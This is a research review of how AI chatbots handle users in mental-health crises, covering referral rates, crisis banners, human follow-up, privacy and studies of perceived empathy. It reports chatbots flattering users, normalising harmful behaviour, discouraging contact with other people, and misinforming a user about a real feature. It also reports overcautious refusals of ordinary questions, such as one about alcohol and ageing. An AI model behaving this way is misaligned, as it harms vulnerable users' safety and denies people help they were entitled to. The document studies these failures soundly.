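*Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) scored referral and continued conversation separately. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 8B and a version of Grok, mostly from early 2025. Four psychologists wrote 68 standalone messages that would oblige an American therapist to stop and assess the danger. Thirteen concerned threats to the user's own life, and the rest covered violence, abuse, psychosis and neglect. Three experts marked whether each reply did the five things that Judd's therapists looked for in OLMo.

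GPT-4.1 expressed empathy and urged the user to seek help every time, but seldom named a specific service. Grok never named one. DeepSeek named one most often, scoring 0.83 out of 1, but it never invited the user to keep talking, and neither did Gemini, GPT-4.1 or Llama. Claude had the best overall score, 0.88, because it usually named a service and invited the user to keep talking. In one test message, the user said they were going to end their pain. Gemini replied with little more than a phone number. GPT-4.1 gave no number, said it couldn't offer the support they needed and told them to talk to someone who could.

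The ranking is less certain than it appears from the scores. Santos and colleagues report 30 replies per model, but the scores they give for individual behaviours are all multiples of one sixth, as you would expect if each score were based on six replies. If so, one reply could move a model from 0.83 to 1.

*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, published in July 2025, found a similar gap between advice and referral in therapy chatbots. All of the chatbots recommended contacting someone when the researchers reported a passive wish to be dead. Many gave a hotline number, but often only after the researchers asked how to reach a human, a follow-up question that a person in crisis may not ask.

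Some chatbots were still giving wrong helpline numbers in December 2025, when Hart tested several for The Verge in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*. Writing from London, Hart told them about struggling, considering self-harm and needing someone to talk to. Some refused to engage, and others offered services in the wrong country.

By October 2026, chatbots were good at spotting distress but still often did not refer users to help, according to Nix's TIME report, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026). The research it describes appears to be DistressBench, a test by the AI company Scale AI. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of test conversations, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified the distress but did not direct the user to a resource such as a suicide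 hotline. The problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead. Voss's headline is wrong because 35% is the share of conversations, not of chatbots.

That result is hard to reconcile with the test by Liao and colleagues, in which general-purpose chatbots usually referred users to crisis help. Part of the difference may be that Liao's simulated users all had suicidal thoughts. Distress is a broader category, and for some distressed people a friend or a family doctor would be a better referral than a crisis line.

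### The banner and the plan

The app shows a banner separately from the model's reply, so the banner can appear even when the reply is poor. Anthropic, for instance, runs a classifier that triggers one in Claude. The best evidence on whether banners appear when they should comes from a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. About 40 million people a day were using the service within weeks of its release, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

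OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct suicidal users to the 988 crisis line. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* describes a banner that reads "Help is available" and links to crisis lines. The banner appeared reliably when the fictional patient made vague, passive statements about suicide. But it was less likely to appear when the patient described a specific plan, as TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that the banner appeared in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal ideation.

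This is the reverse of what a clinician would want, because having a plan is one of the main signs that someone may act soon. Fourteen invented cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but this pattern is worse than random failure because the people most likely to need the banner don't get it. Ramaswamy's team thought it might be the most consequential failure in the study, which also covered physical emergencies.

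### Does anyone call?

All of these tests used fictional users, so they can't show whether a real person would call the number. The closest evidence comes from the study of the Sona chatbot. In its first phase, Glasner and colleagues emailed crisis and mental health resources to 56 people who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm and had not answered the phone. Two (4%) acknowledged the email.

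That figure is a poor estimate of how many people use a crisis number. Someone can call a crisis line without replying to an email, and many of the 56 may not have needed a crisis line, because the screening question also picks up mild and passing thoughts. The figure does suggest that people who are sent contact details rarely reply to the sender. Glasner and colleagues concluded that future services should focus on phone calls and text messages.

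AI companies could produce much better evidence. A company can count how many people tap the link in a banner, and a crisis line can ask callers how they found it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a picture of ChatGPT's crisis banner but no figure for how many people use it. Without such figures, a company that shows the banner more often can't tell whether more people reach help as a result.

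Some people will not call a crisis line whatever the chatbot displays, but others may be put off by the effort of starting again with a stranger. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether a chatbot could make a warm handoff. With the user's agreement, it could open a text conversation with the crisis line and pass on a short summary that the user had approved. This would offer less support than a nurse walking a patient to the next clinician, but it would spare the person from having to explain everything twice.

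### An alert to someone the user chose

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult ChatGPT user name one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may alert in a crisis. It extends a system that already alerted parents of teenagers with linked accounts.

The user adds the contact in ChatGPT's settings, and the contact has a week to accept the invitation. After that, software checks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they agree the concern may be serious, the contact receives an email, text message or app notification.

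The alert says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, with a link to advice on how to do so. It includes no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour but does not guarantee this.

This design follows good practice by getting users' consent while they are well and telling them about an alert before it goes out. A human reviewer should also catch some false alarms, which can frighten the contact and embarrass the user. However, a contact who is asleep may not see the message until morning, and the alert helps only if they respond well. It could also make things worse if the contact is the wrong person, such as a partner the user is afraid of.

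The greatest weakness of Trusted Contact so far is that many users have never heard of it. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that neither its reporter nor her editor, nor several other users they asked, had received any notice of it. A colleague then opened a new account on her phone. The app asked her to pick a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It gave the right answer only after the reporter insisted that the feature was OpenAI's.

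An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations. In a typed conversation, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is a bad moment to ask someone to find a settings page, choose a friend and wait for the friend to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer OpenAI to offer it to everyone before any emergency. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

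Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who reviewed Sophie Rottenberg's log, tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People who had lived through suicidal crises had asked for something similar in focus groups held by her organisation. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, is less confident that the feature would suit people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Those who believe they are a burden may not want to name a contact. Lockman doubts a chatbot can work through that belief with someone and help them choose a contact, as a therapist can. She still regards the feature as one more chance of human support.

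### A call from a clinician

Sona goes further by sending its alerts to trained counsellors. In this human-in-the-loop arrangement, a trained person reviews or takes over the cases that software flags. Glasner and colleagues studied it with two groups of American adults recruited online in April and July 2026.

Every participant answered the PHQ-9, and any score above zero on item 9 sent an alert to the clinical team's messaging channel and showed the participant a pop-up with crisis numbers. The first available clinician marked the alert as taken and phoned the participant. In phase 2, the team added a program that checked conversations with Sona for signs of suicidal thoughts, and sent text messages to people who didn't pick up the phone. Phase 2 participants also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so more alerts were likely.

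| Number of people who | Phase 1 (April) | Phase 2 (July, with 30 days' follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first screening | 624 | 650 |
| Triggered at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
| Spoke or wrote to a clinician | 25 | 73 |
| Completed the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions | 22 | 53 |
| Were having suicidal thoughts at that moment | 0 | 1 |
| Completed a safety plan | Not reported | 15 |

Clinicians first tried to make contact quickly, after an average of 11.2 minutes in phase 1 and 11.5 minutes in phase 2, and always within an hour. The phase 2 average covers only the 91 of 284 alerts for which the team could calculate a time. Yet clinicians reached only 31% of participants with alerts in phase 1 and 42% in phase 2. In an outside test, the program that checked conversations flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts, so the main obstacle here was reaching people rather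 than detecting risk.

The 11 minutes also exclude the time between a disclosure and the end of the conversation. Sona was instructed to respond to disclosures as they occurred, but the program that alerted clinicians read a conversation only after it had ended. If someone disclosed a plan in the first minute of an hour-long chat, the measured delay would have begun only when the hour was over. Checking during the conversation is technically possible. Supportiv studied a combination of AI detection and real-time human response on its own peer-support service in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026).

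Clinician cover was also limited. In phase 1, the questionnaire was available only on weekdays between 8 am and 7:30 pm Eastern time, so that a clinician would be free to respond. In phase 2, clinicians worked around the clock, but only five days a week. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. These alerts depend on when people choose to talk, so a service can't schedule them as it can a questionnaire.

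Text messages seem to have helped. They accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2, compared with 58 by phone and five by email. The one participant who was acutely suicidal had not responded to calls, emails or texts after a first alert. After a second alert 30 days later, the person ignored the phone but answered a text, then described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. But the improvement from 31% to 42% can't be credited to texting alone, because the participants and the hours of cover had also changed.

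Many people who didn't answer a clinician kept using the chatbot. In phase 1, 48 of the 56 whom nobody reached had at least one more conversation with Sona, 444 in total. This doesn't show that they were safe, but it suggests a better way to reach them. In the next conversation, Sona could have asked whether they had seen the missed call and when would be a good time to talk. Glasner and colleagues propose testing such prompts.

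The study doesn't show whether the calls helped. Of the phase 2 participants who had screened positive at the start, 83 answered again after 30 days and 50 did not. Among the 83, 45 no longer reported any thoughts of death or self-harm, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have improved anyway. The participants were also easier to serve than many people in crisis. Most were employed, and 72% of those reached in phase 1 and 60% in phase 2 were already receiving mental health care.

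The authors list the company Digital Therapeutics and the University of California, Los Angeles, as their employers. They evaluated Sona's standing protocol, so an independent team should repeat the study before other services rely on its results.

### How many clinicians would ChatGPT need?

Sona's clinicians handled 284 alerts over the 30 days of phase 2. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Giving each of them half an hour with a clinician would take 600,000 hours, so OpenAI would need 15,000 clinicians working about 40 hours a week.

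The total depends heavily on its assumptions. NPR's estimate of 1.35 million people, based on 900 million users, would require about 17,000 staff. The same share of November 2026's 1.2 billion users would require 22,500. Clinicians also cannot spend all 40 hours in conversation. If notes, breaks, training and unanswered calls took up 40% of their time, the original 15,000 would become 25,000. But many people would not pick up, which would reduce the number of staff needed. If clinicians reached 42% of them, as in Sona's second phase, the conversations alone would occupy about 6,400 staff.

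Sorting users by risk more accurately would do the most to reduce the number of clinicians needed. Glasner and colleagues suggest that software could first ask users the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, and clinicians could reserve immediate calls for those who report current suicidal thoughts. If one in ten of the 1.2 million needed a call, 1,500 clinicians could cover them. But some people at risk would answer no, especially if they knew that a yes would bring a phone call, and a denial is weak evidence of safety. Glasner and colleagues want researchers to test the questions in a chatbot before anyone uses them this way.

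At full scale, even the reviews behind Trusted Contact would require 2,500 reviewers, assuming five minutes for each of 1.2 million cases. OpenAI can manage with a small team only if few users have named a contact or if the software sends reviewers few of those users' conversations.

Giving out a crisis number shifts the work to crisis lines. If all 1.2 million people called for half an hour, the lines would need the same 15,000 staff, spread across many countries and languages. An AI company that sends the lines more callers without helping to pay for more counsellors may only make people wait longer.

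### Police, privacy and consent

Clinicians in the Sona study involved emergency services after one of the 365 alerts in the two phases, for the participant who had described a plan by text. The participant declined a full assessment and a safety plan, and their emergency contact did not respond, so the clinician asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check. The service coordinated with local police, who visited. The participant denied any intent to die, accepted information about local services and stayed at home.

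Nobody can say whether that visit prevented a death. The denial may have been true, or the person may have made it to get the police to leave. The clinician had good reason to act and had tried every gentler option first. An automated system that called the police after every alert would have sent them hundreds of times.

Even if OpenAI sent the police to only 1% of the 1.2 million people, there would be 12,000 visits a week. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that such visits can be dangerous for members of minority groups who already face a higher risk of police violence. Fear of such a response already keeps some people silent, so a policy of calling the police could protect some users but lead others to say nothing.

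OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might refer imminent threats to other people. Mathias Habib's family allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services before his death in April 2026, so they are objecting to something OpenAI had openly declined to do. The case for telling a parent is much stronger for a 15-year-old than for an adult, and it doesn't require the police.

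Therapists also break confidentiality when a life is in danger, but they normally tell patients about that limit at the start. By contrast, Saltz and Leibowicz point out that users of the chatbots they reviewed often can't tell how long a company keeps their disclosures, who analyses them or whether they become training data, and that these chatbots aren't covered by an equivalent of American medical privacy law. Human review, even when meant to help, adds another person who reads those disclosures.

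Clear notice that a clinician may call matters even when people welcome the help. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants who had triggered alerts. They appreciated hearing from a clinician, and one respected the app more because somebody was paying attention. But several were surprised by the call, including some who remembered the in-app warning. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned without warning. Another suggested putting the notice on a separate page at sign-up instead of in a line in the terms of service. All seven had agreed to be interviewed, so people who resented or avoided the call are probably missing from the sample.

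The notice may also have changed what people disclosed. Participants knew before they answered that reporting suicidal thoughts could lead to a call, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some may have played down such thoughts. A company can test for this by telling randomly assigned groups to expect different kinds of follow-up, then comparing how many people in each group disclose suicidal thoughts and how many accept help. The choice between privacy and safety depends on these effects, which both sides mostly have to guess for now.

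For people who already have a therapist, Glasner and colleagues suggest the less intrusive option of contacting that provider instead of emergency services when it is safe to do so. Agreeing to this in advance might have helped Rottenberg, but it would have required her consent, and she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist.

### What the law now requires

California and New York have begun to set minimum rules by requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Moen treats these laws as the main legal response to the failures in the published tests. Illinois has instead restricted the use of AI in therapy and, according to Scienceline, New Mexico has also restricted AI in mental health care.

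A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has a protocol and whether its chatbot gives out a crisis number. It is much harder to establish whether anyone then reaches a counsellor, and a company could have a protocol even though its crisis banner failed to appear for users with a suicide plan. Restrictions on AI therapy also leave a gap, because many people in crisis confide in general-purpose chatbots that are not sold as therapy. Emily Haroz, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins suicide prevention centre, opposes banning the technology from mental health care but told Scienceline that it needs safeguards and continued monitoring.

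## What do users say is missing?

Most people who turn to a chatbot in distress say that it helped. Those who complain say that chatbots misunderstand them, offer generic comfort and forget earlier conversations. They also describe a sense that nobody is really there, and crisis messages that feel like being turned away. These complaints come from people in crisis, ordinary app users, people who only imagined using a chatbot, and professionals trying one out.

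### People who used a chatbot in a crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 53 American adults who wrote, in May and June 2025, about their most memorable experience of turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Two thirds had used ChatGPT. The researchers defined a crisis as an acute emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. About 40% of respondents had been upset by something involving another person, such as a family fight, a partner's infidelity or a parent's death. Others had a worsening mental health condition or felt overwhelmed by life in general. Only four described active suicidal ideation.

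A third (33%) used a chatbot because they feared people would judge them, 32% because they couldn't reach a professional or a peer at the time, and 26% because they didn't want to be a burden. Some had very few people to turn to. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having trouble with.

Forty-two of the 53 respondents (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% tried a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning.

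The respondents were much less keen on crisis lines. Twenty-eight (53%) had never tried one, and only three of the other 25 said they were often or always likely to use one in a crisis. Nobody reported contacting a crisis line after the conversation, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One person grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

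Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should prepare people to contact someone, for instance by helping them choose a person and decide what to say. The advice is sensible, but the absence of calls to crisis lines is weak support for it. Few respondents were suicidal, so many may have thought a crisis line wasn't meant for them.

How the team recruited respondents also affects the 79%. It advertised through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and paid $50 for a survey that took about 45 minutes. The respondents were therefore people who already followed mental health news or were looking for help, and were well enough to write at length. The survey missed anyone who had died or was still in a severe crisis, and people who had tried a chatbot once and found it useless probably had less reason to take part. The figure describes these 53 people and can't be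 used to estimate how often chatbots help in a crisis.

### Suicidal users report similar benefits but more harm

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal ideation that year, which allows a comparison with those who had not. Most had access to care, with 71% in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The table compares respondents' reasons for choosing a chatbot over a person with those from the smaller survey.

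| Reason | 53 people in crisis, in their own words (%) | 202 recent users, choosing from a list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of burdening someone | 26 | 62 |
| Fear of judgement | 33 | 53 |
| Nobody to talk to | 32 | 40 |
| Professional help too expensive | Not counted separately | 31 |
| Professional help not available soon enough | Not counted separately | 29 |

The percentages in the second column are higher partly because people tick more reasons on a list than they think to write down. The list also had more items about relationships than about access to care. Even so, fear of being a burden was the most common reason and the one people most often named as most important. Many who ticked it had someone they trusted, so a chatbot that tells them to "reach out to someone you trust" is recommending what they came to it to avoid.

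Twenty-one percent feared what would happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if the participant was admitted to hospital.

Three quarters of the participants found their conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful often or very often. People who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as the others, but more destabilising experiences, more reliance on the chatbot and more harmful behaviour from it. Across the whole sample, 54% recalled a chatbot normalising a harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those with them, and 90% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year.

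More frequent use does not explain the difference, since it was unrelated to how often people reported these behaviours. Chatbots may respond worse to people at higher risk, or those people may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly. The survey can't show which, because it relied on people's memories, not transcripts. It does show why satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, since someone may be pleased with a chatbot that agrees with a harmful belief, and the same people can report both comfort and harm.

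Of the 107 participants who said it was very or extremely important that a chatbot help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 (61%) said the chatbot did so often or almost every time.

### Replies that miss the point

Complaints that a chatbot misunderstood the user mostly concern older, scripted chatbots. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* (Haque and Rubya, 2023) analysed 6,245 app-store reviews of ten apps, six of which only let users choose from preset replies. Reviewers described conversations that went in circles and apps that treated every problem as distorted thinking, even when something terrible had really happened. One wanted a way to tell the chatbot that it had misunderstood. A reviewer who had used an app in a crisis wrote that its replies had nothing to do with their messages and made them feel worse. Another typed "emergency" during a panic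 attack. The app ended the conversation, and when the user tried again, it asked them to write down their feelings.

*Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) reports similar failures in two chatbots, Wysa and Replika. In June and July 2023, eight people, including a social worker, trainee psychotherapists and crisis line volunteers, tested them by playing clients like those they saw at work. When the social worker, in her role as a client, told Wysa that she was being abused, it offered her a grounding exercise. A social care worker playing a homeless client couldn't get Wysa to take homelessness into account at all. Replika was more conversational but no safer. It suggested selfies to the tester playing the abused client and told one playing a suicidal client that they were important, followed by "XOXO".

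These professionals had two years' experience on average, and most talked to each chatbot for less than half an hour. Their reports are evidence that such replies occurred, but not of how a real client would have felt. The chatbot versions they tested are also more than three years old.

Newer chatbots follow what people write far better. Siddals and colleagues (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, for their mental health. Many of the benefits they described were familiar from research on scripted chatbots, such as constant availability and freedom from judgement, but the sense of being deeply understood was new. Newer chatbots still misunderstand people, though more often they mistake a person's purpose than their words. In a later study, a user was musing about how alcohol affected him more as he aged, and the chatbot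 answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor.

### Generic comfort and forgetting

Users complained about repetitive replies before chatbots used language models, and they still do. In *Thematic Analysis on User Reviews for Depression and Anxiety Chatbot Apps*, Ahmed, Aziz and colleagues (2022) collected more than 200,000 reviews of 11 apps and found "noncreative conversation" among the main themes of the negative ones. Only 9% of the reviews they analysed were negative, but they had excluded apps with an average rating of four stars or lower.

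In the 2026 survey, 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and most of them said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who reported more of these replies also reported worse outcomes after their conversations, such as stronger urges to harm themselves. The correlation (0.37) was almost as strong as the one for flattery and excessive agreement (0.39). That doesn't prove that generic replies cause harm, since someone who already feels worse may judge the same reply more harshly. But Varadarajan and colleagues have good reason to treat repetition as a possible safety problem, because a person who doubts that anyone is listening may take a stock phrase as confirmation.

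Forgetting has a similar effect. One participant said ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, which made them feel worse. Another complained that the chatbot never continued from the last conversation and gave the same answers as before. Someone who has disclosed a suicide attempt then has to disclose it again. Better memory would help, but the company would have to store those disclosures, and participants also cared a great deal about knowing the limits of their privacy.

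When users rated seven qualities they might want from a chatbot, honesty about its uncertainty and limitations came first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5. Emotional warmth came last, at 3.99, though most users still considered it important. They may have given higher ratings to what they felt was lacking, since nearly all had already received warm replies, while 74% had encountered flattery or excessive agreement.

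### Nobody on the other side

Some people object to confiding in software at all. *Behavior Emotion Therapy System and You* (Osmanovic Thunström, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2020 survey of 87 volunteers about a mental health chatbot that did not yet exist. When asked whether they would talk to one anonymously, 37% said yes and 49% said maybe. One respondent didn't want to discuss feelings with a computer "because it doesn't have any", but thought a chatbot might be useful for very embarrassing subjects. These answers are predictions, made more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

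*Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care* (He, Zheng and Ding, 2023), a review of AI health apps for consumers, found the same objection among people with more experience of such apps. In 8 of 32 studies, users felt that AI lacked empathy and was impersonal. Some preferred doctors because doctors could comfort them. The review counted studies rather than users, so it doesn't show what share of users felt this way. It is also weak evidence about how people in a suicidal crisis experience current chatbots, because it covered research published up to March 2023, most of it on physical health, including studies of apps that explain X-ray reports or heart tracings.

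Some people in crisis are drawn to a chatbot because it isn't a person. One of Ajmani's respondents wanted to speak to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". Software can't be worn out or hurt by what it reads, which makes it easier to confide in. For the same reason, it has no stake in whether the person is alive tomorrow, so its kindness may not help someone who longs to matter to somebody. Engineers can't simply fix this complaint without losing part of what people value.

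When a chatbot acts as though it had feelings, a person who wanted a listener they couldn't burden can even end up looking after it. Moylan and Doherty describe an earlier study by Laestadius and colleagues, *Too human and not human enough*, which analysed 736 Reddit posts about Replika. Many users had formed close attachments to the chatbot. Some worried that their own mental health was affecting it, for example when it spoke of not wanting to be alive.

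### When a crisis message feels like rejection

A chatbot can hurt users when it refuses to continue or advises them to seek help elsewhere, even if the response is meant to protect them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had met with a refusal. One interviewee felt ashamed, as though they had said something wrong. Another became angry and sad and felt he "was losing a friend". The man the chatbot had told to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he obviously knew he could.

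One user avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a police visit and because the service had once checked her location. A clinician, guessing at how users would react, said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them".

A user's first reaction may also change. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so the advice was easy for him to follow. In the survey, users and professionals together rated refusals as slightly harmful in the short term (3.49 on a seven-point scale) and roughly neutral in the long term (4.07). They judged examples from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented. Several of the refusals that interviewees had received themselves were unrelated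 to suicide, including one about a prayer.

Users already complained about unwanted crisis messages in the earlier scripted apps. A reviewer of Woebot, quoted by Haque and Rubya, wanted to talk about suicidal thoughts that were not an immediate danger "without having to worry a real person", but the app kept responding with automatic warnings. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user says they were recounting their life rather than asking for help, and each automatic crisis prompt made them angrier. Such users see the messages as false positives, and they may be right, but the chatbot can't determine this with certainty.

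Few users seem to want crisis information removed. In the 2026 survey, most people who had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support said that chatbots should make such suggestions. Participants also ranked six responses to someone who says they are thinking about suicide and partly want to act. Their top choice was for the chatbot to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources, ahead of showing them immediately. They disagreed about instantly connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

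Participants at highest risk had the weakest preference for being referred elsewhere. Varadarajan and colleagues compared the average ranks of three responses that offered resources or a human with those of three that continued the conversation. Participants without past-year suicidal ideation preferred resources or a human by 1.30 places. The gap was 0.54 among those with suicidal ideation and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk, who therefore had almost no preference either way. All participants were imagining a crisis and might choose differently in a real one. Still, a company that designs its crisis response around the average user may end up with one that suits people who are not in crisis.

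Whom a chatbot suggests contacting may matter too. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of participants contacting someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with whether they later contacted a professional. People with supportive friends may be more likely to receive the first kind of suggestion and to act on it, so the survey can't show that the suggestion led them to make contact. A trial could test this by randomly varying whom the chatbot recommends and asking participants whom they contacted.

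## Do chatbots lack empathy, and could that be fixed?

In experiments, people often rate AI-written replies to someone's troubles as more empathic than replies by humans. Yet users complain of stock phrases of comfort and a sense that nobody is there. Both findings can be true because "empathy" covers several different things, and a person rating a written reply can judge only some of them.

The best-known early result comes from medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a 2023 study in which licensed clinicians scored answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum without knowing who had written the answers. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. In a 2024 study, 64 patients gave ChatGPT-4 an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and expert physicians 2.70.

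### Understanding, sharing and caring

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides empathy into three parts: understanding what another person feels, sharing some of that feeling while knowing it is theirs, and caring about their welfare enough to act. Suppose a man writes that the evenings have been unbearable since his wife left. A friend who reads this may understand that he is lonely rather than angry, feel some of his sadness, and care enough to ring him that evening.

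A reader can judge understanding fairly well from a written reply by checking whether it names the right feeling. The reader can't tell whether the writer shares that feeling, because "my heart aches for you" reads the same whether or not the writer feels it. Caring can't be seen directly either, but a reader can check whether the reply includes a question about the man's safety, and the man will find out whether anybody phones him.

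According to the same paper, AI may well match people at recognising emotions, but it feels neither joy nor sorrow. A chatbot's claim to share someone's pain is therefore untrue, however well phrased.

Health care often uses a less demanding definition of empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that the field usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a chatbot can plausibly do. So part of the dispute over whether chatbots have empathy is about how to define it.

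For someone in crisis, it is useful to distinguish expressed empathy, the caring words in a reply, from felt empathy, the recipient's sense of being understood and cared about. Onlookers can score only the words, so researchers who want to measure felt empathy have to ask the recipient.

### What onlookers prefer

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4 with five crisis counsellors, all volunteers at a Toronto helpline organisation who were trained to handle crises by telephone. The counsellors and GPT-4 wrote replies to the same ten short first-person accounts, half of good experiences and half of bad ones. Online participants then read one human and one AI reply to each account, rated the compassion of both from 1 to 5 and chose the better one.

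Among the 126 participants who didn't know the source, the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher, and participants chose them 74% of the time. Among the 121 who saw accurate labels, the lead fell to 0.38 points, and participants chose the AI replies 62% of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

In a further experiment, 58 participants saw labelled replies and also rated how understanding, validating and caring each one was. GPT-4's replies scored highest on all three, with the largest lead on caring (3.24 against 2.69). The participants were rating how well the words expressed concern, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can express concern very well even though software has no concern for anyone.

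The design also favoured the AI. Crisis responders normally talk to people and can use their tone of voice, wait through a silence and ask a second question. In this study they had to write a single message to nobody in particular. Their replies scored no better than those of untrained people the researchers had selected for compassionate writing, so the task probably made little use of what crisis training teaches.

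*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) observes that claims of AI's superiority rest on replies to short emotional passages. Such tests can't detect the repetition that users complain about, because a sentence that reads well once may irritate someone who sees it every night.

### What recipients feel

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, studied chatbot empathy by asking the people who received the replies. About 500 participants each described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply written by either another participant or Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers told each recipient, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from a human or from Bing. They varied the real author and the label independently so they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed source.

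Recipients felt more heard by replies that an AI had written, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language statistics course, reanalysed the team's public data on 455 recipients. On a seven-point scale of feeling heard, AI-written replies averaged 5.74 and human-written ones 5.17. Replies labelled as AI averaged 5.13 and those labelled as human 5.81, a gap of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). The two effects nearly cancel, so recipients would feel about equally heard by a chatbot and a stranger if both were honestly labelled.

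The AI label lowered recipients' sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points, and the AI's wording raised it by only 0.64, so the two effects did not cancel. Bing Chat did best at identifying recipients' emotions, the part of empathy that researchers can check most directly, and was more accurate at it than the human responders.

A second group of experiments varied only whether replies were labelled as human or AI. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote every reply. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had (d = 0.34). Across the studies, the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and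 caring. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI to help write a reply also found it less empathic.

The finding has held up with a newer model. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study at Stanford as a class project, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 participants. Average ratings were high under both labels, at 9.15 out of 10 for "human" and 8.46 for "AI". The gap was if anything larger than before (d = 0.47). Participants rated responses labelled "AI" significantly lower on sharing and caring, but not on understanding.

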